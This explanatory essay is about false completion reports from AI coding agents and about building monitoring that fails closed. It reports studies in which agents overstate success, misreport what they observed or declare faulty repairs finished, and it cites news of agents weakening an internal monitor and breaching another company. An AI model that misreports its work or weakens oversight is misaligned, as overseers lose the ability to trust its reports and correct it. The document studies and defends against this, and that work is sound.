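*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examines reports from real work in SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers voluntarily recorded in public software projects. The researchers drew two separate samples to answer different questions.

A random sample of 500 sessions yielded 435 usable reports. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels. Claims that the surviving records couldn't settle did not count as false, so the true share may be higher.

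To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, researchers collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted the error. They could classify 339 claims from these cases.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the code to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported 14 |
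| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for a silent audio player without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check belonged to the previous version |

Some claims fall under two headings, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The shares cover errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Users can notice a missing feature more easily than a wrong theory about its cause, so the shares among all errors could differ.

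When agents overstated their success, they had usually done some real work. In one session, the agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. The limit had changed, but the page still requested only 100 results at a time.

Correcting such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent and tool time. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes.

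The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. They tested it on 2,356 claims whose status they could determine. The published error rates imply that it caught 421 of 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms. When simply asked "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", the same model caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the researchers' list of error types or from other parts of the procedure.

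FaithDetector reads the agent's own history of commands and results, so it works only if that record is honest.

### Repairs that held for a second

An agent can check its work properly and still be wrong a moment later. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 tasks that involved repairing faulty business software while simulated users kept sending it requests. It also included a special version of one task in which no repair could last, because a process outside the agent's reach reintroduced the database fault about once a second. The agent had to say whether it had resolved the fault.

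On the normal version, all 17 runs repaired the fault and reported it correctly. On the special version, 11 of 17 runs reported the fault as resolved and six reported it as unresolved. The tool output shows that in each of the 11 runs, the agent had made a test entry in the database that succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned, which explains the false reports.

In these reports, the agent drew too strong a conclusion from an outdated observation. The test entry showed that the database worked at that moment, but the agent reported a lasting repair. All 17 runs used one model configuration, and Fu and colleagues present the result as evidence about their checking program, which rejected all 11 false reports. The result isn't an estimate of how often agents in general make this mistake.

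In 756 of 1,948 failed runs on the main benchmark, the agent declared the work finished while the service was still outside its normal limits, even though nothing had tricked it. In some of these runs, a queue was still draining or a restart was still under way. In others, the agent had removed the cause of the problem but not the damage, such as duplicate records.

Telling agents to wait longer might not help, because they may keep making changes. In 329 runs, the agent took every step of the correct repair but then failed a safety check, for example by raising a connection limit too far after already fixing that limit. The checking program instead let the agent finish, then monitored the system for three minutes without the agent running.

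### Completion contracts

The framework also needs a rule for when to end a task. Wang and colleagues compared two common rules, neither of which checks whether the work is done, in 12 scenarios with eight models. Relying on a status marker from the model led to a task completion rate 13.0 percentage points lower than when the framework stopped at the first reply without a tool call. Missing markers ended 22.7% of sessions under the marker rule, and premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. The two groups also had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

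Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, propose taking that decision away from the agent. Their completion contract works as follows:

1. **Terms.** Before the agent receives the task, the operator fills in a template with a condition that a program can check, a start time, a deadline, the party responsible and a plan for recovery. The agent has no say in the condition.
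2. **Observation.** While the agent works, a separate program with read-only access checks the condition at fixed intervals. This verifier runs outside the agent's session, and its readings never reach the agent. It ignores what the agent says about the result.
3. **Verdict.** The verdict is "Fulfilled" if an observation made by the deadline met the condition. It is "Violated" if the verifier could read the state but didn't find the condition met in time, and "NotDetermined" if it couldn't read enough to decide.
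4. **Gate.** The system releases the agent's completion report only after a "Fulfilled" verdict, so it fails closed.
5. **Recovery.** After a violation, the verifier looks for the cause. If the agent never made a valid request for the right target, the system runs it again with the correct target. If the agent did its part, the system waits for the service. If both fell short, it reruns the agent and then waits, and if the cause is unclear, it escalates and checks once more.

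When an agent misses a deadline but later succeeds, the record shows a violation followed by a verified recovery, so an operator can still count how often agents deliver late.

For the refund agent, the condition could be that the payment provider lists the $40 refund to customer 881 as settled by 14:05. The recovery plan would need more care than in the published tests, where the agents copied and deleted files, because a refund is riskier to repeat. The operator should have a person review any unclear case before the agent retries.

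### Completion claims without a gate

Orzechowski and colleagues tested the contracts on a live service that stores files at several independent sites. Changes take time to spread between these sites, so the service can accept a request well before it takes effect. In the first task, the agent had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. The deadline was 30 seconds, and the verifier checked every three seconds. Each of seven models ran the task eight times.

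When no fault was deliberately introduced, 23 of the 56 attempts missed the deadline. Agents claimed success in 21 of those 23, and did not claim completion in nine of the 33 attempts that met the deadline. The researchers then delayed the transfer by 35 seconds so that no attempt could meet the deadline. In a second task, deleting a file from every site, 16 of 56 attempts missed the deadline.

The table shows how four common ways of deciding that a task is complete would have handled the same attempts.

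| Basis for accepting completion | Misses accepted, normal copying | Successes not accepted, normal copying | Misses accepted, delayed copying | Misses accepted, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 of 23 | 9 of 33 | 37 of 56 | 12 of 16 |
| No failed call or health alarm | 14 of 23 | 1 of 33 | 47 of 56 | 11 of 16 |
| A language model reading the transcript | 0 of 23 | 20 of 33 | 1 of 56 | 0 of 16 |
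| One look at the files when the agent reports | 1 of 23 | 0 of 33 | 0 of 56 | 9 of 16 |

Call-and-health monitoring did worst during the delay, because every component was healthy and every call succeeded while the file had not yet arrived. The language model that read the transcripts almost never accepted a miss, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Checking the files once worked well for copying but badly for deletion, so an operator can't assume that a check that suits one task will suit another.

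The number of misses depends on the deadline. If the deadline had been 20 seconds instead of 30, 41 of the 56 normal copies would have missed it, and at 40 seconds, 20 would have missed it. Nineteen never arrived, because the agent had sent no request or had named the wrong target. Some models gave a site's display name where the service needed its internal identifier, and the service accepted the call without moving the file.

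Clearer instructions reduced misses but not the tendency to report them as successes. In a follow-up comparison, agents that were told the exact target, condition and deadline, and told to keep checking, missed 8 of 56 attempts, while agents with the original instructions missed 23. The agents with clearer instructions still reported 6 of their 8 misses as complete.

### Results with the gate

In new trials, the verdict controlled the agent's report. All 56 normal copying tasks ended in a verified completion, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. With the delay, every first attempt missed its deadline. Of those tasks, 53 recovered and the other three were explicitly marked "unverified". All 50 deletion tasks that could be set up correctly also reached completion.

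Later observations contradicted none of the 109 completions that the gate accepted in the copying tasks. With that many trials, the true rate of contradicted completions could still be as high as 3.4%. The later observations checked only file size, as the gate did, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed both. The result therefore shows that the verifier measured file size reliably, but not whether checking file size covers everything the user wanted.

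Finding the cause of a miss was less reliable than detecting it. In 18 of 55 trials with the deliberate delay, the agent never made a valid request, so the evidence could not show the slow transfer. The verifier named the right cause in the other 37. Its explanation matched the researchers' judgement in 28 of 39 misses without a deliberate fault. A wrong explanation can slow recovery, but it can't make the gate accept a false completion.

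The gate added only 5 to 17% to the model charges for the two models whose bills the researchers could compare, and the verifier used little processor time. Writing the conditions may take more effort. The tests used one template for each of two simple tasks, and a task such as resolving a customer's complaint has nothing as easy to check as a file size. Orzechowski and colleagues designed the system for agents that make mistakes, and did not test it against agents that try to evade it.

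### Whether the agents knew

The records from the copying task come closest to showing whether an agent knew its report was false. Agents had looked at some evidence before making 20 of the 21 false claims of success.

| What the agent had read | False claims | Most likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing had arrived at the target site | 6 | Overconfidence or knowing falsehood |
| The service had accepted the transfer job | 5 | Overconfidence |
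| The file did arrive, but after the deadline | 5 | Overconfidence about the timing |
| The folder contained data, though not from this file | 4 | Overconfidence from the wrong reading |
| No check | 1 | Overconfidence |

The counts and readings come from the paper, and the last column is an interpretation of them. The paper's deadline analysis includes only four late arrivals, so at least one case may belong in another row.

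The agent is most likely to have known its report was false in the six cases in the first row, because it had evidence to the contrary. But the record would look the same if the agent had expected the file to arrive within seconds or had misread the result. Distinguishing these explanations would require a different experiment, such as one that showed agents the same failed result and varied only their incentive to report success.

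The other studies don't settle the question either. In the *Incident-Arena* stress test, the successful test entries suggest an honest mistake. An admission in SWE-chat shows how the agent responded to a complaint, but not what the model took to be true when it wrote the report. The coding agents that answered 93.6% of direct questions clearly had access to the missing facts, but may have omitted them only for brevity.

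Most of the mid-task errors in the stage labels made the agent look less far along than it was, which is some evidence against deliberate deception. In another StageIF test, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the task still needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as unfinished as before. This result is more ambiguous, because the models may have used "completed" to mean that their own part was over.

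A completion gate can reject a false claim without establishing why the agent made it, but the operator's next step depends on the cause. Checking again later corrects a stale observation, and a more detailed report form may reduce omissions. If a refund agent knowingly reports payments it never made, the operator should revoke its access to the payment service.

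## Why securing only the sending side is not enough

At 14:10 the refund agent finishes a batch and finds that 30 of 400 payments failed. It reports "failed", with the correct time, the next number in its sequence and a valid signature over the whole message. The report still has to pass through a collector, a signature check, a store, a display and an alert rule before it reaches an employee, and a fault in any of them can stop it.

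### One report after it arrives

The collector should verify each message's signature before accepting it. But a programmer may have turned verification off for a test and forgotten to turn it back on. Nobody will notice, because genuine messages get through either way. With verification off, the collector also accepts a forged "all sent" message that an intruder submits ten seconds after a genuine one, and the display shows the forged message because it is newer.

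A collector that verifies messages needs a rule for those that fail. Suppose the agent got a new key last night and the collector still has the old one, so every message now fails verification. If the collector only logs the error, the agent's status stays at yesterday's "healthy". The timeout should catch this, since the collector has accepted nothing for hours, but it won't if the collector records each message's arrival time before verifying the signature.

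A valid signature can also come from the wrong agent. A carelessly written collector with forty public keys on file might try them all and accept the message if any of them verifies the signature. Any agent can then report under another agent's name. For example, a sub-agent mistakenly set up with the refund agent's name could replace that agent's "failed" status with its own "healthy". The collector has to check the signature against only the key registered to the name in the message.

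The monitor's clock matters as much as the agent's. Suppose the monitor accepts messages signed within 30 seconds of its own time, and its clock is ten minutes slow. The monitor will reject the agent's current messages as future-dated and accept replayed messages that are ten minutes old. If the clock stops when the last heartbeat is three seconds old, the monitor will keep computing an age of three seconds, and a 25-second timeout will never expire.

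People can still miss a failure after the store has recorded it correctly. A web page that has lost its connection can keep showing a row as green when the store holds "failed". An alert rule may work correctly but phone an employee who has left the company. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its internal monitors kept recording findings while alerts to people were off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

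### The end-to-end argument

Network designers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that must copy a file from computer A to computer B without damage. Computer A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and computer B reassembles the file and writes it to its disk. A disk fault, a bug in the copying code, a memory error, a lost packet or a crash can each spoil the copy.

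The designer could strengthen every step, but other people wrote most of the programs involved. Saltzer and colleagues recommend a single check at the end. Computer B reads the finished file back from its disk, calculates a checksum and sends the checksum to A, which compares it with that of the original. If the checksums differ, the program transfers the file again. This check covers every step between the two disks. A network that guarantees perfect delivery removes only one of the threats, so the program still needs the final check.

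Signing a status report lets the collector detect any change made before the report arrives, but it does not protect the report in the steps after the collector.

At MIT, several local networks exchanged data through computers called gateways, which verified a checksum on each hop. Programmers knew about the checksums and assumed that transmission was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes. Some source files of an operating system passed through that gateway repeatedly and were corrupted. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

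A status system has the same gap if the collector verifies a signature, discards it and stores a plain entry that reads "failed". Any program that handles the entry later can change it without anyone being able to tell. The store should keep the signed message so that the display or an employee's own tool can verify it again just before using it.

Saltzer and colleagues treat the earlier checks as a way to improve performance, which the designer weighs against the resources they use. If a network drops one packet in a hundred and losses are independent, a file of 100 packets arrives complete about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets would need about 23,000 attempts on average. Retrying individual packets sends far less data than resending the whole file.

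Without signatures, the person or program receiving a report can't tell a true one from a forged one, so the final check depends on work done on the sending side.

Designers also have to decide who or what counts as the end. Saltzer and colleagues compare a telephone conversation with a recorded voice message. In a conversation, a late packet is worse than a damaged one, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Delay does no harm in a recording, but the listener can't ask for a repeat, so accuracy matters more. Heartbeats and logs differ similarly. Resending a lost heartbeat a minute later barely helps a monitor that watches for crashes, whereas an auditor needs every log entry and can wait for it. For the report of 30 failed payments, the end is the person or program that can stop the next batch.

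### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the largest blackout in North American history cut power to up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). It began in northern Ohio, in the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, found that FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working that afternoon without anyone in the control room realising.

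Operators rely on alarms because nobody can watch thousands of readings at once. FirstEnergy's analysis suggested that the alarm software stalled while processing one event. It produced no further alarms, and new data piled up until it overflowed the memory set aside for it.

| Time | Event | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Nobody notices that alarms have stopped |
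| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The server running the alarm software fails, then its backup | Automatic pages go to the computer staff, who don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server | Diagnostics show every program running; alarms stay frozen |
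| 15:19 | AEP phones again | The operator has no trouble or alarms, so sees no problem |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating" | First sign that anyone there has recognised the fault |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails | The uncontrollable cascade begins |

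For 88 minutes the operators took the absence of alarms as a sign of normal operation. The sending side was working for most of that time. Equipment in the field kept reporting, and FirstEnergy's computers generally kept collecting valid data and passing it to AEP and to MISO, which coordinated reliability in the region. The operators could have checked the readings screen by screen, but had no reason to think they needed to.

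Several faults on the receiving side combined that afternoon. FirstEnergy had not set up its system to raise an alarm when the alarm software itself failed, although this was possible. Automatic pages reached people who could repair a server, but the grid operators heard nothing. While both servers were down, the pens on the paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line. The investigators found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this.

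When the main server failed, the program moved to the backup still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. At 15:08 the staff checked that the programs were running but didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, which is the same mistake as relying on a heartbeat thread.

MISO did receive alarms about switches opening in FirstEnergy's network, but its staff had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed the alarms. MISO also had a program that could help predict which lines would overload if another one failed. An analyst had turned off its automatic five-minute schedule to fix a problem and forgot to turn it back on. Someone discovered this at about 14:40, but missing data about another line kept the program from working properly until shortly before the cascade. MISO learned of the Harding–Chamberlin failure that evening, from a log.

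Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, the first while carrying only 44% of its rated load. But with an alarm at 15:05, the operators would have known that they had lost a major line and, under the rules of the time, had 30 minutes to restore the network's ability to survive another loss. The task force's modelling indicates that cutting off enough demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. It is unclear whether the operators would have done so, because FirstEnergy didn't routinely calculate what a further failure would do.

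*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability body, excludes "the alarm processor failed" from its list of causes and instead blames decisions and failures to act by people and organisations. Consistent with this, the task force found that FirstEnergy had no procedure to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working, and none to test those tools effectively after a repair, although the alarm software had failed before.

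### Five stages in a row

A rough calculation with invented probabilities illustrates the effect of such weaknesses. Suppose a failure of the refund agent has to pass through five stages before it triggers a response.

| Stage | Chance that it passes the failure on |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the failure | 0.90 |
| The network and collector deliver the report | 0.99 |
| The signature check and store keep it | 0.99 |
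| The display and alert rule show it | 0.95 |
| A person reads the alert and acts | 0.90 |

The chance that all five work is

$$0.90 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.75$$

so about one failure in four leads to no action, even though no stage is worse than 90%. If the operator makes the first stage perfect, the total rises to only about 0.84. No improvement to the agent can push it higher, because the other four stages set that limit.

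| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| A perfect first stage | 0.84 |
| A second person who also gets the alert | 0.83 |
| A second person, and an alert path at 0.99 instead of 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Both of these and a perfect first stage | 0.96 |

Multiplying the stages' success rates assumes that the stages fail independently. If the same few incidents cause most of the failures at several stages, the overall success rate is higher than the product. It is lower if the stages work well on ordinary days but badly when the agent fails. For example, a power cut in the data centre can stop the agent and the collector at the same time.

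The second person adds so much because two independent readers, each 90% reliable, both miss an alert only 1% of the time. The gain shrinks if both depend on the same phone network, or if each assumes the other will respond. FirstEnergy's backup server was supposed to provide the same kind of independence.

The calculation describes accidents only. An attacker who wants to hide a failure needs to break just one stage and will pick the easiest.

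### Checks that fail closed

A receiving side that fails closed shows green only when it has current evidence for that status. The collector marks an agent "unverified" when a signature check fails, and records arrival times only for messages that pass. The display calculates each status's age itself and turns the row grey after 25 seconds, even if it has lost its connection to the store. Saving an alert rule with an empty recipient list is an error.

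Genuine traffic doesn't test whether the collector rejects bad messages, so the operator has to send it some: a heartbeat with an altered status, one signed with another agent's key, and one that is an hour old. If any of them turns a row green, the check isn't working. Running this test every night takes seconds, and it would detect that a programmer had left verification off.

The check can cause false alarms. A mistake in replacing the collector's keys turns all forty agents' rows "unverified" at once, and an employee who has seen that happen three times may switch the check off. It helps to keep "unverified" separate from "failed" and to respond to it by suspending large payments and calling whoever manages the keys, because restarting forty healthy agents would make things worse.

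### Test alarms and acknowledgements

Checking each component separately would have missed FirstEnergy's fault, because the diagnostics at 15:08 found every program running. A better test is to create an artificial failure at one end and wait for the result at the other. For the refund system, a dummy agent reports "failed", the report passes through the same collector, store and alert rule as a real one, and an employee must confirm it within ten minutes. If nobody does, a separate program raises an alarm by another route.

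If FirstEnergy had sent a test alarm every ten minutes, one would have gone missing by about 14:24, before the first line tripped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended annual independent testing and certification of control-room computer systems. Annual tests can reveal that a system has no alarm for its own failure, but detecting a stall on the afternoon it happens requires far more frequent tests.

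Calling a person every ten minutes to test the alarm would mean 144 calls a day, which nobody will answer. The operator can instead have a program check every ten minutes that a test alarm reaches the phone company, and have a test call placed to a person once a week. If the phone number stops working, the operator will learn of it from the weekly test after half a week on average.

A short run of successful tests is weak evidence that an alert path is reliable. A path that works 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent tests in a row. To be 95% confident that the path works at least 99% of the time, the operator needs 299 tests without a failure. That would take twelve and a half days with hourly tests and almost six years with weekly ones.

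An acknowledgement that a message was delivered does not show that the receiver acted on it. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a packet to the sender for every message it delivered. Saltzer and colleagues report that these packets were never very helpful to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the application at the receiving end could report that.

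A phone alert has similar levels. "Delivered" means that the phone received it, and "acknowledged" means that someone pressed a button, perhaps just to stop the noise. An alert can also reach an organisation and change nothing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI received an alert from a security monitoring tool on 27 June 2026, and missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. For the refund agent, the alert should stay open until the payment service's own records show that the next batch is on hold.

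Saltzer and colleagues mention an alternative in which the receiving computer takes responsibility for the action when it accepts the message. A paging service can work like this if it keeps calling the next person on its list until someone takes the case. The operator then depends on that service and on somebody keeping the list up to date.

### A second reader

A second monitor that receives the same signed messages by another route protects against a fault in the first. It should run on different machines, with its own clock and copy of the public keys. If both monitors use the same software, one bug can stall both.

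In 2003 FirstEnergy effectively had second readers of its grid's status. AEP saw the Star–South Canton line trip from its own end and phoned within five minutes, but the operator who took the call trusted the lack of alarms over the caller's report. So when an outside observation contradicts an agent's or a monitor's belief that all is well, the observation should take precedence until someone resolves the contradiction.

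A second reader also needs the power to act. MISO had less authority over its members than some other coordinators, and it hadn't signed an agreement with FirstEnergy that would have given it more. The task force still held that MISO should have issued directives. If the finance team also receives the refund agent's reports, it should be able to put payments on hold without first convincing the team that runs the agent.

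### Witnesses for a shared record

Two readers can each verify everything they receive and still hold different histories. Someone who controls the agent's record and its signing key can send each reader a different version. For example, entry 4 might be a $900 payment to an unknown account in the operator's copy, with the hash e65f, and a $9 refund in the auditor's, with the hash b210. Both records are correctly chained and signed, so neither reader finds anything wrong until they compare the hashes for entry 4.

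Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the number of entries and the latest hash it has approved:

1. The record keeper sends the witness the new count, the new hash and the data that links them to the previous ones.
2. The witness checks that the new record extends the one it approved before, with nothing changed or removed.
3. If so, it signs the new count and hash. It never signs two different hashes for the same count.
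4. A reader accepts a record only if enough witnesses have signed it.

How many are enough depends on how many might cheat. With $n$ witnesses and $q$ required signatures, two conflicting records need $q$ signatures each, so at least $2q - n$ witnesses must have signed both. If at most $f$ witnesses are dishonest, conflicting records are impossible when

$$2q - n > f$$

If there are three witnesses and two must sign, two sets of signers may have only one witness in common, so a single dishonest witness is enough to support two histories. Requiring three signatures from four witnesses raises the minimum overlap to two, so the arrangement can tolerate one dishonest witness. It also keeps working if one witness is offline.

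Witnesses prove that everyone has the same record, but they don't prove that the record is true or put separate records in order. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had to reconstruct the sequence of events from thousands of data items, often from recorders whose clocks were not synchronised. If the refund agent, the payment provider and the collector each keep their own log, synchronised clocks save an investigator that work.

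### Who monitors the monitor

The collector can crash like any other program, so it should be monitored too. The simplest way is to have the collector send its own heartbeat to a small outside service that phones the operator if the heartbeat stops. That service also needs monitoring, and however many layers are added, the last one is always unmonitored.

Each layer still helps if it fails for different reasons than the others. If the collector and the outside service are each down 1% of the time, independently and without anyone's knowledge in the collector's case, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. Two monitors that watch each other give the same protection, as long as they don't share a power supply or a network. A monitor's heartbeat, like an agent's, should depend on real work, such as having verified a test message in the last minute.

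Some operators end the sequence with a person who expects a message. For example, a manager might receive a note every morning at nine that forty agents reported overnight and that the last test alarm was answered. If the note doesn't come, the manager should ask why. But people are poor at noticing what is missing, as the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts suggest.

A stronger approach is to make the monitor's failure cause an effect that somebody will notice. The payment service can require a recent signed permission from the monitor, just as a sub-agent's credential can depend on its parent's heartbeat. If the monitor dies, refunds stop, and customers complain within hours. The drawback is that each monitor failure causes an outage. This approach also wouldn't detect a monitor that keeps signing permissions without reading any reports.

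### The case for securing the sender first

There are still good reasons to start with the agent. Outsiders can verify a signed report even a year later. If the alert path was broken when the reports came in, the operator can repair it and go through the stored reports again. But repairing the receiving side can't add a signature to a message that was sent without one, and if anyone can forge reports, even a perfect alert path will deliver the forgeries.

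Recipients can also check signed messages locally. For example, the payment service can verify a sub-agent's credential without contacting the operator. One good sender design then works for every service and reader.

However, portable evidence helps only if someone looks at it, and often they look too late. AEP and MISO had accurate data about FirstEnergy's lines while there was still time to act, but MISO found the first failure in its logs only after the blackout. An operator who wants evidence to settle a dispute next year should secure the sender first, but to prevent the next batch of wrong refunds, the report has to reach someone who can stop it within minutes.

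Local checking moves the receiving side from the collector to the payment service, which has its own clock, stored keys and code for handling failed checks. Every fault described for the collector can occur there too. An operator with forty services has forty such checks to test.

The order of work should also depend on how much time and money each fix takes. In the five-stage example, the first and last stages are equally weak, so perfecting either one gives the same improvement. Adding a second person to the alert list takes a few minutes and achieves nearly as much. An operator whose agents already sign their heartbeats but who has never tested the phone alert should test it before buying attestation hardware.
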